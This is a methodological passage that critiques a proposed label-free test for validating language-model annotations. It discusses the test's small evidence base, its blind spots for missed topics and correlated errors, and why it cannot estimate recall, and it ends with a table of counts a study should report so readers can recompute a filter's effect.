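*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a test that needs no human labels. Hansen argues that people are subjective, inconsistent and often tired, and that experts are expensive. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but she cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of them use language models for their tasks, so a supposedly human benchmark could contain another model's mistakes.

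Her idea is that a correct label should help a model to write a text similar to the original. The test has four steps:

1. A model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone.
2. The model writes many new passages with that label, using a prompt that describes the original's general content, length and style.
3. Software converts all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar the new passages are to the original on average.
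4. The researcher repeats the calculation with generated passages in place of the original. If the real passage scores lower than nearly all of them, the researcher rejects the label.

The result counts only if the model passes two preliminary tests. It should label each passage it has written with the label the passage was written for, and passages written for different labels must differ clearly. For an extract from a bank's annual report, the model labelled all 100 of its own negative passages as negative. The extract then passed the main test with a similarity of 0.623, just above the cutoff of 0.621.

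Hansen's experiment on topics is the closest to filtering. She asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two topics for each of five passages, one that the passage discussed and one that it didn't. Nine of the ten answers were right. The model wrongly said that the bank extract discussed investments, and the test rejected that answer. The test also rejected two of the nine correct answers, so Hansen reasonably calls it conservative.

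Ten answers is a small sample, and the only mistake in it was a false positive. The model didn't miss any topic that was present, so the experiment provides no evidence that the test would catch such misses, which are the errors that matter most in a filter's discards.

The test would probably often accept wrong labels. For example, a long job posting might mention remote work only once, like those the model missed in Farahat's study. Passages written for the label "not remote" would describe similar jobs at similar length. The posting would differ from them by only a sentence, so the test could easily accept that label.

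The test can also fail if the model misapplies the criterion in the same way when it labels and when it writes. Hansen acknowledges that these errors can cancel out, but considers this very unlikely because her example requires the model to swap positive and negative in both directions. A less extreme error seems more plausible. A model that recognises only explicit complaints would discard implicit ones and might include similar texts among its examples of non-complaints. It would then label those examples as intended and could pass all the tests. Li and colleagues make a similar point about medical judges, which may miss errors that models from the same family tend to make.

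Even when the test works, it doesn't give an error rate. A label can fail because it is wrong, the prompt is poor or the passage is ambiguous, and some correct labels fail too. Researchers therefore can't use the share of discards that fail to estimate the false omission rate or calculate recall.

The test may be more useful before filtering begins. When Hansen changed the scale from three levels of sentiment to five, the model gave the intended label to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be "mostly negative". Such a result would show a team that the model can't apply its categories consistently. The team could also use the test to pick out doubtful discards for people to read first. It would still need human labels on a random sample to estimate how many relevant items the filter lost.

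### What a reader needs to recompute a filter's effect

| What the study reports | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| Items retained and discarded at each stage | the number of missed items that a given false omission rate implies |
| Retained items that people read, and how many were relevant | precision and the number of relevant items kept |
| Random discards that people read, and how many were relevant | the likely range of missed items and, with the row above, of recall |
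| Each checked item's chance of selection | reweighted estimates, if people checked some items more often than others |
| The same counts for each group compared | whether unequal losses could explain a difference between groups |
| The outcome for each missed item found, such as its effect size | the bias in an average |
| How many known relevant items the checkers recognised | a correction for misses they overlooked |
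| How many prompts or filters the team tested on the audit sample | limits that allow for repeated testing |
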